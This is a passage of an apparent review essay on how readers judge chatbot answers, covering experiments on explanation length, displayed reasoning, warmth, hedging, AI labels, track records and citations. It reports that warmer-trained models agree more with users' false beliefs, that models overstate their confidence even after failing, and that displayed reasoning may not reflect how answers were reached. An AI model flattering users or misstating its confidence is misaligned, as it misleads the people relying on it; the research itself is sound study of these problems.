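Steyvers and colleagues call the differences between models and readers the calibration gap and the discrimination gap. On the exam questions, readers were badly calibrated mainly because they were overconfident. People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging answers about it.

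The calibration gap depends heavily on which questions people see. The researchers chose questions that covered the full range of model confidence, so the models got only 50–63% of them right. GPT-4o got 85% of the larger set of trivia questions right, so readers who expected it to be right most of the time would have been closer to the truth there. The discrimination gap is more worrying because greater accuracy doesn't automatically close it.

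A score of 0.59 is slightly better than guessing, so the default explanations carried some information. But the answers' confident tone was largely a faked cue, because right and wrong answers both had it.

### Length and polish

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence of about nine words such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

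People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on discrimination as if it had one.

People can also miss mistakes in polished writing when they are looking for them. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several chatbots in three rounds. Fluent, well-organised answers with plausible citations often hid distortions of meaning, and evaluators tended to confuse correctness with other qualities, such as relevance. They relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, but the researchers also changed the scoring forms between rounds, so the denser tasks may not be the only reason.

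### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now show steps of reasoning along with the answer. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects people checking simple facts, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each of 68 participants saw six answers with reasoning that was either sound or contained a planted mistake. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing doubt, or neither. It appeared at once for some participants, after a short delay for others, and only after they clicked a button for the rest.

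| What the reasoning was like | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 |
| Ended with certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| No statement of certainty | 91% | 3.97 |
| Ended with doubt | 84% | 3.75 |

People noticed bad reasoning, but a single sentence about certainty seems to have affected acceptance at least as much as a mistake did. Acceptance differed by 12 points between certainty and doubt, and by 8 points between sound and flawed reasoning. When and how the reasoning appeared made no significant difference, but with only about 23 people in each of those groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

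The study doesn't show whether displayed reasoning helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it varied the correctness of the reasoning rather than the answers. In the Miami example, the flawed version first places the city in California, then contradicts itself and correctly concludes that Miami is not on the West Coast. A participant who rejected the answer because of that mistake would have rejected a right answer.

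Displayed reasoning gives readers two cues: the presence of steps and their content. The presence of steps is a faked cue, because a model can write plausible steps towards a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues also cite work showing that the steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The content of the steps is a partly intact cue, because it helps readers who can check it. Someone who knows where Miami is will spot the mistake, but a person who asks about kidneys because she knows little about them may miss one. Participants said they found the reasoning especially helpful on subjects they knew little about, where they were least able to check it.

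### Missing hesitation

People who are unsure often pause, and their voices and faces may show doubt, but chatbots that reply in text give none of these cues. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, ran seven experiments on how confident people think a machine is when it doesn't state its confidence. In the first, 113 participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. Sometimes the agent was supposedly another person and sometimes a robot, but the same rules generated both agents' choices and response times.

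Participants gave the robot an average rating of 54 and the person 46. The difference was similar when the machine was a "computer algorithm" with no picture (57 and 48). It was smaller when the agents judged which of two countries had more people (63 and 59), and there was no overall difference when they judged emotions from faces. In an experiment where participants could change their own choices after getting advice, the odds of switching were about four times as high when the advice came from an algorithm.

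People may trust AI more because they expect machines to be good at certain tasks. In the last experiment, participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. They then rated the first as more confident (59, compared with 55), even though both were now equally accurate. *The Confidence Trap*, HotHardware's report on the research, suggests a weaker explanation, that people may trust AI more because it lacks emotion and visible cues. The experiments don't support this, since neither agent had a face or a voice, and in the first experiment the robot hesitated as much as the person did.

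Participants also thought agents were more confident when they answered faster. This makes sense for people, who tend to answer faster when they are sure, but a chatbot's delay can depend on how busy the servers are or how much text it has to write. A chatbot's quick reply is therefore probably a faked cue of confidence, while hesitation in the voice and face is missing from a text chatbot altogether. Delay might be somewhat informative if a model spends longer on harder questions, but a reader would have to separate that from the other causes.

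People in these experiments saw simple choices and read no prose, so the results may not fully apply to chatbots. The difference between robot and person was largest at the start and shrank as people watched. A user's first impression of a chatbot's confidence may similarly depend more on beliefs about machines than on the answer.

### Personality and warmth

In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality on the Credibility*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) showed 190 people screenshots of three chatbot exchanges, about landmarks in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. They had GPT-4 rewrite the chatbot's answers to sound high or low in one of five personality traits, with instructions designed to keep the facts the same. Participants rated the credibility of the information out of 7.

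| Trait | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Openness (no reliable difference) | 4.87 | 5.06 |
| Extraversion | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism | 4.58 | 5.20 |

Conscientiousness had the largest effect, but not all of it came from tone. The conscientious recipe gave exact amounts and cooking times, while the careless one said to boil the spaghetti until it wasn't crunchy. Participants may have preferred the more useful recipe. The conscientious answers were also longer, averaging 208 words to 141, but word count had no separate effect on credibility. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the length effect Steyvers and colleagues found, because their answers differed much more in length, from nine words to more than a hundred.

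The neurotic answers included worries about each step of the recipe and questions such as "okay?" and "right?". Byeon and colleagues recommend that designers avoid wording that suggests uncertainty, to keep chatbots credible. That is poor advice for a chatbot that is sometimes wrong, because following it would make the wrong answers more credible too.

A warm tone may be a sign that a chatbot is less accurate. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in 2025 that training five language models to be warmer and more empathetic raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included factual and medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user expressed sadness. In the chat-plus-search experiment, a warm manner made people more likely to agree with wrong answers. Together, these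 results suggest that warmth can make a chatbot both less accurate and more persuasive.

If a chatbot is equally warm in all its answers, its warmth can't help readers tell which ones are wrong, so they needn't distrust every friendly answer. Developers can also produce a warm tone with a short instruction instead of training, which might affect accuracy differently, and readers can't see which method they used. Personality is therefore a faked cue within a single chatbot. When people compare two chatbots, greater warmth might be a sign of lower accuracy, though their instincts suggest the opposite.

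### Hedges and confident phrases

Readers respond strongly to explicit statements of confidence. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on a trivia answer after different phrases:

- "I am certain it's": 96%
- "I'm fairly sure it's": 68%
- "I would answer it's": 68%
- "I'm pretty sure it's": 52%
- "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's": 0%

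Each experiment had only 25 participants, so the gap between "fairly sure" and "pretty sure" amounts to about four people, but the difference between the top and bottom of the list is too large to be chance. The pattern resembles the confidence heuristic people use with human advisers.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges in a more realistic setting. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up whatever they liked. Most participants also saw answers, with links, that Microsoft's Copilot had produced in 2023, and four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's unclear, but it seems".

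| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Some first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, even though the researchers placed them at random. A hedge was just as likely on a right answer as on a wrong one, so its likelihood ratio was 1. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to check. In the group with first-person hedges, participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Because half the answers were wrong, almost anything that made people check more was likely to help.

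Participants inferred more from the hedges than the hedges conveyed. Of the 186 people who saw them, 102 thought the system was hedging because it couldn't answer the question properly, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected it was hedging to avoid liability or because it wasn't allowed to give medical advice.

Later work suggests that readers draw only some of the conclusions they should from a chatbot's expressions of doubt. In the experiments reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people did not think a chatbot was more confident in its definite answers when it sometimes refused to answer, even though a chatbot that declines when it is unsure should be more reliable when it does answer. General warnings also have limited effects. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who were told about the risks of using chatbots for health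 questions trusted them less than people who weren't (2.73 compared with 3.13 out of 5), but were about as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on them.

More detailed signs of uncertainty are not always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing which parts of an answer were uncertain. People who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens (words or word fragments) agreed with the AI more and were more confident in their own answers than people who saw it marked on the relationships between items. The type of display didn't affect how much more confident people were when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

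A chatbot's confidence can also affect how sure people are of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who worked with a highly confident AI stayed more confident after the AI was gone. Feedback during the task reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

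### How well chatbots state their confidence

Confident wording has often been an unreliable cue in tests of language models, because the models didn't use it mainly when they were right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Sree Harsha Tanneru and colleagues, in which language models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of quality. It also cites work by Eikema and colleagues (2025), who found that models used hedging words inconsistently but that further training could make their hedges better match their uncertainty.

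Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025) reports a test in which Google's Gemini had to identify 20 sketches. Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 right, but it averaged fewer than one. Afterwards, it estimated that it had got 14.4 right. The task was unusual for a chatbot, so the size of the error is weak evidence of how chatbots do on medical or factual questions. But the test does show that a model may not lower its stated confidence even after doing very badly.

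Colombatto and Fleming note that people usually become less confident as a task gets harder, whereas some models become more confident. Readers used to human advisers would then be misled most on the hardest questions.

In these tests, stated confidence was largely a false sign of accuracy. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the figures can't establish how accurately chatbots in late 2026 state their confidence. Newer models get more questions right, which by itself would make a constant claim of 94% confidence less exaggerated, but no more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

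Steyvers and colleagues suggest another reason, besides training on human ratings, why a model's prose doesn't match its internal confidence. A model writes one piece of text at a time, so once it has stated an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it. If so, a chatbot might express doubt better before it states an answer than after.

### Whether a calibrated hedge would help

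If a chatbot hedged mainly when its internal confidence was low, its hedges would be a reliable cue. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit using data from their second experiment, in which explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's confidence. They kept only the cases where the wording happened to match that confidence. With GPT-3.5, for example, "not sure" counted as a match when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, and "sure" when it was above 75%.

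In these matched cases, readers' discrimination was 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o, up from about 0.6 with the default explanations. Their calibration error also fell for all three models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. With GPT-3.5, the average discrimination across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, still better than the default.

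The matched wording did not help participants answer the exam questions themselves. They could recognise more of the doubtful answers but didn't know enough to improve on them. A hedge is more useful to people who can look things up, as participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could.

Forcing a model to sound doubtful can also change its answer. When Steyvers and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to explain briefly why it was not sure of a correct answer about colliding carts, it ended up endorsing a different, wrong answer. A developer would need to check that adding a hedge does not change the rest of the answer.

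The main objection to calibrated hedges is that some right answers will carry them too, and readers will trust those answers less. The results from Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of when this cost outweighs the benefit. In the group with first-person hedges, people were about 3.7 points less accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the AI was right, and 8.4 points more accurate when it was wrong. If *p* is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, the hedges improve accuracy overall when

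8.4*p* > 3.7(1 − *p*)

which is true when *p* is above about 0.31. For impersonal hedges, which had larger effects in both directions, the threshold is about 0.43.

Half the answers in that experiment were wrong, so even random hedges met the threshold for doing more good than harm. A more accurate chatbot has to hedge more selectively. For example, a hypothetical chatbot that gets 95 out of 100 questions right and hedges four of its five wrong answers can hedge only about nine of its correct answers before first-person hedges do more harm than good. The thresholds are rough, since they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. Readers might also respond more strongly to a chatbot's hedges if they learned that those hedges were reliable.

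The calculation also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the woman with the bad back needlessly avoids ibuprofen, she can take something else, but if she wrongly takes it for weeks, she may damage her kidneys. Hedges could be worthwhile for her even if most of the hedged answers were right. The chatbot's maker may still prefer to leave them out, because people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, versus 3.25 for those who saw none).

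## Chatbot experiments on labels, names and track records

A reader's opinion of an answer depends partly on who or what they think produced it. Researchers can isolate this effect by showing everyone the same answer and changing only the source's name, label or supposed record of accuracy.

A particular chatbot's reputation is different from people's beliefs about AI in general. A chatbot nobody has heard of has no reputation, unlike ChatGPT, but its users still bring beliefs about AI from the news and from other chatbots they have tried.

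### What people assume about a chatbot they have never heard of

Greussing and colleagues (2026) tested "ChatAI", a chatbot that had no reputation because they had invented it. They asked 508 adults in Germany to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then showed them a conversation with ChatAI on the subject. Some participants also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

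The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found ChatAI or how credible they found its answers. More than half of the participants failed a check on what they had read about the data sources, but excluding these participants did not change the result. ChatGPT's own disclaimer was no more effective in the experiments on trickle-down economics.

People's existing attitudes towards chatbots mattered far more than the disclaimer. The reported effect sizes imply that attitudes accounted for roughly 23% of the variation in trust and the disclaimer for roughly 0.5%, after allowing for the other factors measured. Frequent chatbot users also trusted ChatAI more. These correlations may partly reflect some people's tendency to give high ratings to everything, but they suggest that people judge a chatbot with no reputation largely by their general beliefs about AI.

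The result is weaker evidence about whether disclaimers are useful. ChatAI's answers were correct, so an effective disclaimer would have made people doubt them wrongly.

Sundar's machine heuristic predicts that people will find a machine's answers more objective than a person's and trust them more for that reason. Greussing and colleagues tested this with another 1,059 people, who read the same sunscreen advice from either ChatAI or a human scientist.

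People rated the scientist as more trustworthy than ChatAI (5.64 versus 5.11 out of 7) and the scientist's information as more credible (5.38 versus 4.96). Perceived objectivity was associated with trust, consistent with the theory, but people thought the scientist was more objective than the machine.

One explanation is a negative machine heuristic, the belief that machines lack the flexibility to interpret and evaluate. The advice ended by recommending the sunscreen, and a recommendation requires judgement as well as facts. This explanation would fit Colombatto and Fleming's finding that people attributed more confidence to machines when the task was spotting faint patterns, but not when it was reading emotions. But a theory with both a positive and a negative version can explain almost any result, so it is testable only if researchers specify in advance which tasks should trigger which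 belief.

Both sources also seemed more objective to participants who saw the conversation unfold gradually, with typing indicators, than to those who saw it all at once. Greussing and colleagues had expected the opposite. The typing animation is another faked cue, because it has no bearing on whether sunscreen is safe.

The scientist was also a harder comparison for the chatbot than a non-expert would have been. A meta-analysis of 440 results from research published between 2002 and 2023 on consumers' responses to AI found that people responded less favourably to AI than to human experts, by 0.27 standard deviations. When the humans were non-experts, the difference was 0.01. Only 83 of the results involved non-experts, and many concerned algorithms that don't answer questions in prose. Still, people comparing a chatbot with a stranger on a health forum may not rate the chatbot lower.

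General beliefs about AI can also change quickly. In the same meta-analysis, people's thoughts and judgements about AI were 0.31 standard deviations less favourable than those about humans in studies from 2015 to 2019, but no less favourable in studies from 2020 onwards. The ChatAI experiments took place in October 2023 and February 2024, so the gap between chatbot and scientist may have changed since.

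### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested whether giving an unknown chatbot a profession makes its advice more credible. They showed each of 1,502 American adults advice from one of three sources: a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" described as custom-trained on medical data, or ChatGPT, described as a general-purpose system.

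Two of the scenarios were about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol and going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Some participants got advice that matched common expectations, such as seeking emergency care immediately. Others got advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

| What participants saw | Credibility of the advice (out of 5) | Should the patient follow it? (out of 4) |
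|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice, all sources | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice, all sources | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message mattered more than the source. This is true for people's judgments of whether the patient should follow the advice, where the advice's intuitiveness explained about 5% of the variation and its source about 1%. But for judgments of credibility, each explained about 3%. The comparison also depends on the advice the researchers chose, since odder advice would presumably have made intuitiveness look more important.

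Readers who judge advice by whether it matches their expectations are using the content check that Sperber and colleagues describe. In this experiment, the check made correct advice seem less credible when it was counterintuitive, especially when the stakes were higher. The credibility gap between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was 0.48 points for chest pain and 0.20 for eggs. The woman who takes lisinopril could make the same mistake. Shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription, so a warning that it could strain her kidneys may seem far-fetched to her.

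Participants did not favour the AI nurse over ChatGPT, despite the nurse's supposed training. They may have assumed that ChatGPT already knew enough medicine, or may have needed to see the two side by side. Either way, their indifference was sensible, because anyone can call a program a nurse and, unlike a human nurse, it has no licence that a patient can look up. People sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was only 0.18 and came from an exploratory analysis.

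Participants also did not see the AI sources as less politically biased than the human nurse, even in a scenario about freezing eggs to preserve fertility, contrary to what the machine heuristic would predict.

Claims of expertise made little difference in politics either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers labeled the message as written by an expert AI model or by a human policy expert, or left it unlabeled. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels had no significant effect on that shift. More than 90% of people who saw a label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

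### Labels that readers miss

Landrum and colleagues excluded participants who could not say where the advice came from. Their results therefore describe people who noticed the source, which ordinary readers often fail to do.

In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (2026), König, Podszun and colleagues gave 774 Germans a short nutrition text written by ChatGPT and checked by a nutritional scientist. For 383 of them, a sentence directly below the text read: "This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." When the researchers later asked whether the text had mentioned who wrote it, 58.5% of this group said no. Only 135 people, about 35%, correctly named ChatGPT or an AI.

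On average, the label made no significant difference to any rating. Trustworthiness was rated 5.21 out of 7 with the label and 5.38 without it, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Two thirds of readers couldn't recall the label, so it could hardly have had a large average effect.

People who noticed the label were less willing to share the information than those who missed it (3.34 compared with 3.83 out of 7), but they did not trust it significantly less. Noticing the label may not have caused the difference in sharing. People who were shown no label were in between, at 3.61, and did not differ reliably from either group. Those who noticed the label also had more education and knew more about nutrition, so they may simply be choosier about what they share.

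People also rarely pass on the label when they share information. König and colleagues asked participants to draft a WhatsApp message telling a friend what they had read, and 17 of the 569 who wrote one mentioned AI. About half of the participants had seen no label, which lowers the share, but a friend receiving one of these messages would almost never have learned where the advice came from. The Mannheim experiment found similarly poor memory for sources.

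### The average effect of an AI label

AI labels lower credibility a little on average. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) combined 31 studies of news and found a small but statistically significant penalty for articles labelled as AI-written rather than human-written. Wang and Huang (2024), in *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, found much the same in 30 experiments. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a penalty in a sample designed to represent British adults, so the effect is less likely to be limited to people who volunteer for online panels.

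In the analysis by Kim, Lee and Park, an AI label reduced an article's credibility more when a human had actually written it. A chatbot's answers are machine-written, so an accurate AI label may reduce their credibility less than the average effect suggests.

The Social Science Research Council summarises a 2026 meta-analysis of AI-generated misinformation, covering 33,801 people, in which labels lowered credibility modestly on average. The size of the effect varied widely with the label's design and the kind of content. Wording is one source of this variation. In a study described in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*, people found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced".

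Whether an AI label raises or lowers trust may depend on the setting. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *See, trust, and interact*, ran an experiment with 60 pupils at a high school in Henan, China, and analysed 54 valid questionnaires. A simple label identifying an account as an AI bot raised pupils' trust in it and their willingness to interact with it. A similar label on AI-generated pictures in news posts lowered trust in the posts. A longer label, with an explanation that the AI had learned from many images and a request that readers be careful, made pupils less willing to share the news.

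The groups averaged fewer than 20 pupils each, and Chen and colleagues tested many outcomes, so some of these differences could be due to chance. But the contrast is plausible, because a pupil chatting with a bot about courage has little reason to care whether the bot is accurate, whereas an artificial picture of a wildfire casts doubt on the news itself.

Lowering credibility is an improvement only if it mainly affects wrong information. Lin and Zhang tested this by having 433 people judge accurate and false social media posts about science. According to The Debrief, an AI label made the accurate posts less credible and often made the false ones more credible. If this holds up, labels can make readers worse at telling true from false. The Debrief suggests that accurate explanations need nuance, which readers may discount when they think it came from a machine. The gain for false posts is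 harder to explain, unless the machine heuristic makes simple, confident claims seem more objective.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which news readers checked sources more often when they saw a detailed disclosure of how AI and human editors had contributed, but trusted the news less and were less likely to subscribe. It also cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less. This gives writers a reason not to disclose AI use, so a missing AI label is poor evidence that a human wrote something.

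### Being told how accurate a source is

A stated track record is a more promising cue than a label because it is directly about accuracy. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) tested how people respond to one. In the first of three experiments, 100 young adults looked at pictures of household scenes for either 30 seconds or two minutes, then answered questions such as whether the kettle had been black or grey. On some questions, they first saw a partner's answer. The partner was supposedly either another person or an AI trained to interpret images.

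The researchers said that the partner was right 60% of the time in one round and 80% in the other, but it was actually right half the time in both. People followed the partner more when its stated record was better, and the effect was about the same for the AI as for the human.

Some arithmetic shows why a false record can do so much harm. Suppose that someone is right 70% of the time on two-option questions, and that their mistakes are independent of the partner's. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. For a partner with accuracy *p*, the chance that it is the partner is

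0.3*p* / [0.3*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*)]

When the two disagree, the chance that the partner is right is 63% if it is right eight times in ten overall, so the person should give way. If the partner is right six times in ten, the chance is 39%, and the person should keep their own answer. If it is right only half the time, the chance is 30%, so someone who believed the eight-in-ten claim and gave way at every disagreement would be wrong in 70% of them.

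When people in the first experiment compared their partner's memory with their own, they also rated the AI's as more reliable than the human's, although the two partners were equally accurate. But they did not follow the AI significantly more than the human. A questionnaire alone would have suggested something like the machine heuristic, which people's choices showed little sign of.

In the second experiment, each of the partner's choices came with a rating instead of an overall record. The ratings were "very likely", "likely" and "as likely as not", which participants understood as close to 100%, about 75% and 50%. The ratings were again false, because half of the choices were wrong at every level, but people followed the two higher ratings more than the lowest. In the third experiment, the ratings were true, and people who had seen a picture only briefly relied more on both higher ratings,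 not just on "very likely" as they had with the false ratings.

Honest ratings for each choice can improve both calibration and discrimination, whereas an honest overall record can improve only calibration.

### Learning how accurate a source is

Users can also build up a track record themselves by checking answers, though this takes more checking than they might expect. Suppose a new chatbot is equally likely to get 80% or 60% of questions right. Each right answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, in favour of the 80% rate. Each wrong answer has a ratio of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, so one mistake cancels out between two and three right answers.

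| Checked answers | Number right | Probability that it is the 80% chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 71% |
| 20 | 16 | 86% |
| 30 | 24 | 94% |

Even if a user checks ten answers and the share that are correct is exactly what you would expect from the better chatbot, the user has a 29% chance of being wrong about it. The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's accuracy stays the same across topics and updates, which Magnus gives reason to doubt.

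People learn from such evidence, but imperfectly. Feedback helped people pick the more accurate adviser in Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, though many still chose the other one. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach reported in 2019 that people's trust in a prediction program depended on both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy people then saw. What people saw could change how much the stated figure mattered, so a false claim of accuracy may lose its influence if users see the results.

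Everyday use often provides no results. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh and found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more than infrequent ones (3.43 compared with 2.85 out of 5). They may have learned from experience that it was accurate, but they may equally have used it more because they already trusted it. Using a chatbot often is also not the same as checking it often. One student they interviewed had come to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, and stopped doing so for complex questions only after looking up its references and finding that they did not exist. (The next section covers how people react when an answer turns out to be wrong.)

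### An unknown name against a famous one

The most direct way to measure the effect of a chatbot's reputation would be to give people identical answers under a made-up name and a famous one. The ChatAI experiments did not include a famous chatbot. The nurse experiment came closer by comparing ChatGPT with an AI nurse that was new to everyone, and it found no significant difference between them.

The famous name may still have increased trust. The AI nurse came with a claim of medical training, and Landrum and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT's familiarity and the AI nurse's specialisation could have cancelled each other out. Separating the two effects would take four versions of the same chatbot, combining a famous or unknown name with a general or medical description. Some of the answers would also have to be wrong, to test whether a name that makes people more trusting also makes them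 trust wrong answers.

Surveys offer weaker evidence. Among the Edinburgh students, ChatGPT's perceived reputation had a modest correlation with trust (0.23), but it did not predict trust once Bouyzourn and Birch controlled for six other qualities, including perceived expertise, the strongest predictor. A good reputation may increase trust by making people think that ChatGPT is an expert, in which case controlling for perceived expertise would hide the effect of reputation.

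Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, compared brands in a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Between 35% and 37% of each major platform's users said they trusted AI in general, but trust in individual brands varied more. Among people who had heard of a platform but didn't use it, 60% put Gemini among their three most trusted, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude. Gemini and ChatGPT may be benefiting from the fame of Google and OpenAI.

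Among Claude users the figure was 76%, 35 points higher than among non-users. The gap for ChatGPT was 24 points. Zou concludes that less established platforms have to earn trust through use. But participants weren't randomly assigned to chatbots, and those who already thought well of Claude were presumably more likely to try it. The survey also treats trust largely as a matter of handling personal information responsibly, and someone could reasonably trust Google with her medical history but still doubt Gemini's answers about ibuprofen.

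## Chatbot experiments on citations, confidence displays and shown evidence

Unlike a chatbot's name, links, confidence scores and highlighted passages can differ from one answer to the next, so they could help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They are also easy to test, because developers can add or remove them without changing the answer.

### Citations and trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. The researchers found these by running a Google search on each finished answer, so the answer wasn't based on the cited pages. Some participants instead saw citations taken from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number that showed its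 web address only when someone hovered over it.

Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. According to the abstract, participants still trusted answers with random citations more than uncited answers, but the main text reports a test of this only for answers whose citations people checked. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for uncited answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

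Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%. Because a random citation looks the same as a relevant one until someone checks it, the lower trust in random citations must come from the few answers that people checked, from people who found one bad link and became wary of the rest, or from chance. The reported statistics also make chance look less plausible than it is, because they treat some 3,000 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten.

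People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. By this reasoning, distrust leads people to check. But checking can also cause distrust, especially when the link is about something else. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because participants chose what to check.

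In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 Americans. Participants read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on subjects from gun control to vaccines, and rated their trust in each on a 7-point scale. Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, an effect on trust this large appeared 3% of the time, so the effect is probably real, but it is small. Participants also trusted the answers slightly less when told that AI had written them than when the answers looked like ordinary search results, but by the same test, chance could easily explain that difference.

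For some answers, the researchers replaced one link with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and a fall much larger than 0.05 is unlikely given the data. This was a milder test than random citations because only one link in the answer was bad. Participants who had links spent about six seconds longer on each page than those who didn't, but the difference shrank after the first few questions. There was no sign that participants noticed the bad links.

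Two of the nine answers were already wrong before the researchers changed anything. When Li and Aral searched for government policy to fight inflation, Google's AI listed measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes and raising government spending, and linked to an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly increased trust in this answer, even though that title was a clue that it was wrong. The answer about adult vaccines recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for people aged 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider age range. Links had no significant effect on trust in that answer.

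### Why the results vary with topic and measure

Links significantly raised trust on only three of Li and Aral's nine topics: inflation, jobs that AI might replace, and civilian oversight of the police. They had no significant effect on gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. People with firm political views may judge an answer by whether it agrees with them, so a link would add little. This explanation fits only loosely, because links did raise trust on police oversight, which is also a political subject.

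Sample size is probably part of the reason. Each topic supplied a ninth of the ratings, so its estimate is about three times as uncertain as the overall one, with a standard error of roughly 0.06. Even if links had the average effect of 0.09 on a topic, the result would usually have missed significance. A test across all nine topics suggests that the effect on trust varied by topic, but not that politics explained the variation.

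Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers to political questions more than answers to other questions, whereas Li and Aral's participants trusted the answer on gun control least. The results may differ because Ding and colleagues let people write their own questions and, they suggest, people framed the political ones to fit what they already believed.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, measured preference instead of trust. People typed a question, saw answers from two anonymous chatbots that could search the web, and voted for the better one. The analysis of more than 12,000 votes uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a score and converts the difference between two scores into the odds of winning. With citations included, the odds that the first answer wins are

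e^(*a* − *b* + 0.209*c*)

where *a* and *b* are the chatbots' scores and *c* is the first answer's lead in citations on a standardised scale. If the two chatbots are equally good, a lead of one unit raises the first answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. The same calculation for length gives about 58%.

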